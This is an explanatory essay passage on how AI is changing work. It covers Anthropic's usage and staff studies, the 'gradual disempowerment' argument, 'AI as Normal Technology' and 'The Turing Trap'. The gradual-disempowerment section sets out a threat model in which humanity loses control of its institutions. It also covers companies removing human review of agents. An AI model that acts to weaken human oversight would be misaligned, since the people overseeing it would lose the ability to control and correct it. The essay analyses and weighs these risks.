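Delegating work to AI doesn't always reduce people's involvement. In conversations about work from better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per reply as in conversations about work from the worst-paid, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may be right, or enthusiasts may delegate more. The users were far from typical, since about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics and only 12 percent were women. Only 10 percent thought they would probably lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing theirs.

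Anthropic's experience may show where heavy delegation to AI leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, but human attention was now the scarce resource. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

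This closely matches the middle row of the translation table, where people are the bottleneck and therefore more valuable. But some people benefited much more than others. Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires, and managers looked more for judgement and independence than for technical expertise. People usually acquire judgement in junior jobs, so if other companies do the same, they may later run short of people able to supervise the agents.

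The company also has a reason to remove the bottleneck. Even employees outside technical roles would spend half the working week reading everything their agents write. An agent that can act without approval saves that time, just as an AI that can check its own translations saves the company from paying a checker.

Anthropic sells the product it was studying. Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned its motives shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The company was also growing fast and hiring for more non-technical roles, so its figures are a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a bank will change.

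### Gradual disempowerment

People who lose their wages could eventually lose influence over institutions too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or seeking power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. They think this need matters more than we notice, because we have never seen institutions without it.

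Shops sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled workers who pay taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police willing to follow orders.

If AI could do nearly all of this work, each of these ties would weaken. People without wages would matter less as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little by neglecting everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government dares to order. Obedience is dangerous here because an AI that always does what it is told removes that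 limit.

Competition would make the process hard to stop. A company that has people review its AI's decisions is slower than one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and officers may fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to change laws and public opinion, which makes it easier for them to grow richer.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but decide less and less. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. Either outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, so they think that aligning each AI with its makers' intentions isn't enough.

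The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, including supervising AI. It also assumes that institutions neglect people they don't need, and the evidence for that is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and pay less tax than they once did, but politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day, and that there has never been a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

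*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on uninterrupted progress in AI and on people failing to respond over a long period. Unlike a sudden takeover, a slow decline gives voters many chances to object. Kulveit and colleagues expect those objections to weaken, because people would be losing wealth, political influence and reliable information at the same time.

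### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and that it will change society over decades. They compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers to make good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence of safety.

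They expect people to take on new tasks in the meantime, above all specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. In terms of the task model, they expect reinstatement. They also think companies will want to keep control of their systems because unreliable AI is bad for business.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits a delay in AI's effects on work. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90 percent in office work. Fortune (2026) reports that actual use, measured by what people do with Claude, is only a fraction of that. Overall employment has held up. However, the share of Anthropic employees' sessions devoted to supervising agents has risen from 10 to 22 percent.

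Other evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. AI agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people in March 2026 and worked six times as many by August. In little over a year, mathematicians went from using AI to get unstuck to tidying up its proofs. Both fields have few regulators and quick ways to check results, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these are exceptions. But AI companies do their own research in these fields, and faster research could shorten the delays elsewhere.

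The two accounts disagree more about the long-term value of supervision than about the next few years. If the AI in the translation example took 20 years instead of two to learn to check translations, many translators could retire or retrain first, but a checker's work would still eventually be worth only $40 a day. Delay protects people permanently only if new tasks keep appearing that people do better or more cheaply than AI, or that others insist on having a person do.

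So far, the evidence supports only the first steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Some employers seem to need fewer beginners, and some people review less of what AI does for them. None of these studies shows that governments care less about citizens because AI has replaced their work. The European Commission's preparations to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that at least some governments still expect to give orders to AI companies. But this is weak evidence against the full argument, because governments still rely on human taxpayers and officials almost as much as before.

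### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who also worked on the customer-support and payroll studies, argues that people have more choice about this than they think. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Engineers who aim for imitation build machines that can replace people. Workers then lose economic and political bargaining power and become dependent on whoever controls the machines. They are trapped because they no longer have the power to change the arrangement.

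Machines that let people do new things leave them with bargaining power. Brynjolfsson also thinks such machines create more value than machines that only automate existing work. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of clay pots and free time, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

He argues that engineers, executives and governments all have too much incentive to replace people. For example, US tax law generally taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, so replacing an employee with a machine can be profitable even when the machine is no better. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's similar point that innovators can aim either to automate existing tasks or to create tasks in which people remain important.

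The customer-support assistant kept people involved by suggesting replies and leaving the support worker to send them. But such a design can be easy to undo, because a system that suggests good enough replies needs only a small change to send them itself. A tool that complements one worker can also replace another, as when an experienced programmer with AI agents does what three beginners used to do. Companies and governments can influence which machines engineers build first, but they can't make a person's work valuable if an AI does all of it better for less.

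Ownership matters most in that case. Suppose one company controls the AI that drafts and checks contracts. It could keep the price at $50, sell 800 contracts a day that cost $15 each to produce, and make a daily profit of $28,000. If the 100 former translators owned the company, each would receive $280 a day, more than they earned when they did all the work by hand. If outside investors owned it, the translators would get nothing. If many companies offered the same AI, the price would fall to about $15 and customers would get the benefit.

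Even AI companies accept that this is a political problem. Anthropic says in a policy paper that AI may become a general substitute for human labour and that the central challenge is sharing the gains. Amodei has called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, and the company's staff study suggests that technology employers should give workers shares.

A basic income and a shareholding would both replace lost wages, but the shareholding would be more secure. A government that pays its citizens an income can cut it, and under Kulveit and colleagues' assumptions it would have less and less reason to keep paying it. Shares are harder to take away, though they too depend on courts that enforce property rights. A law that reserves command of the police and army for people who can refuse an order would also depend on courts to enforce it. Citizens who want such protections would do better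 to demand them while employers and governments still need their work.
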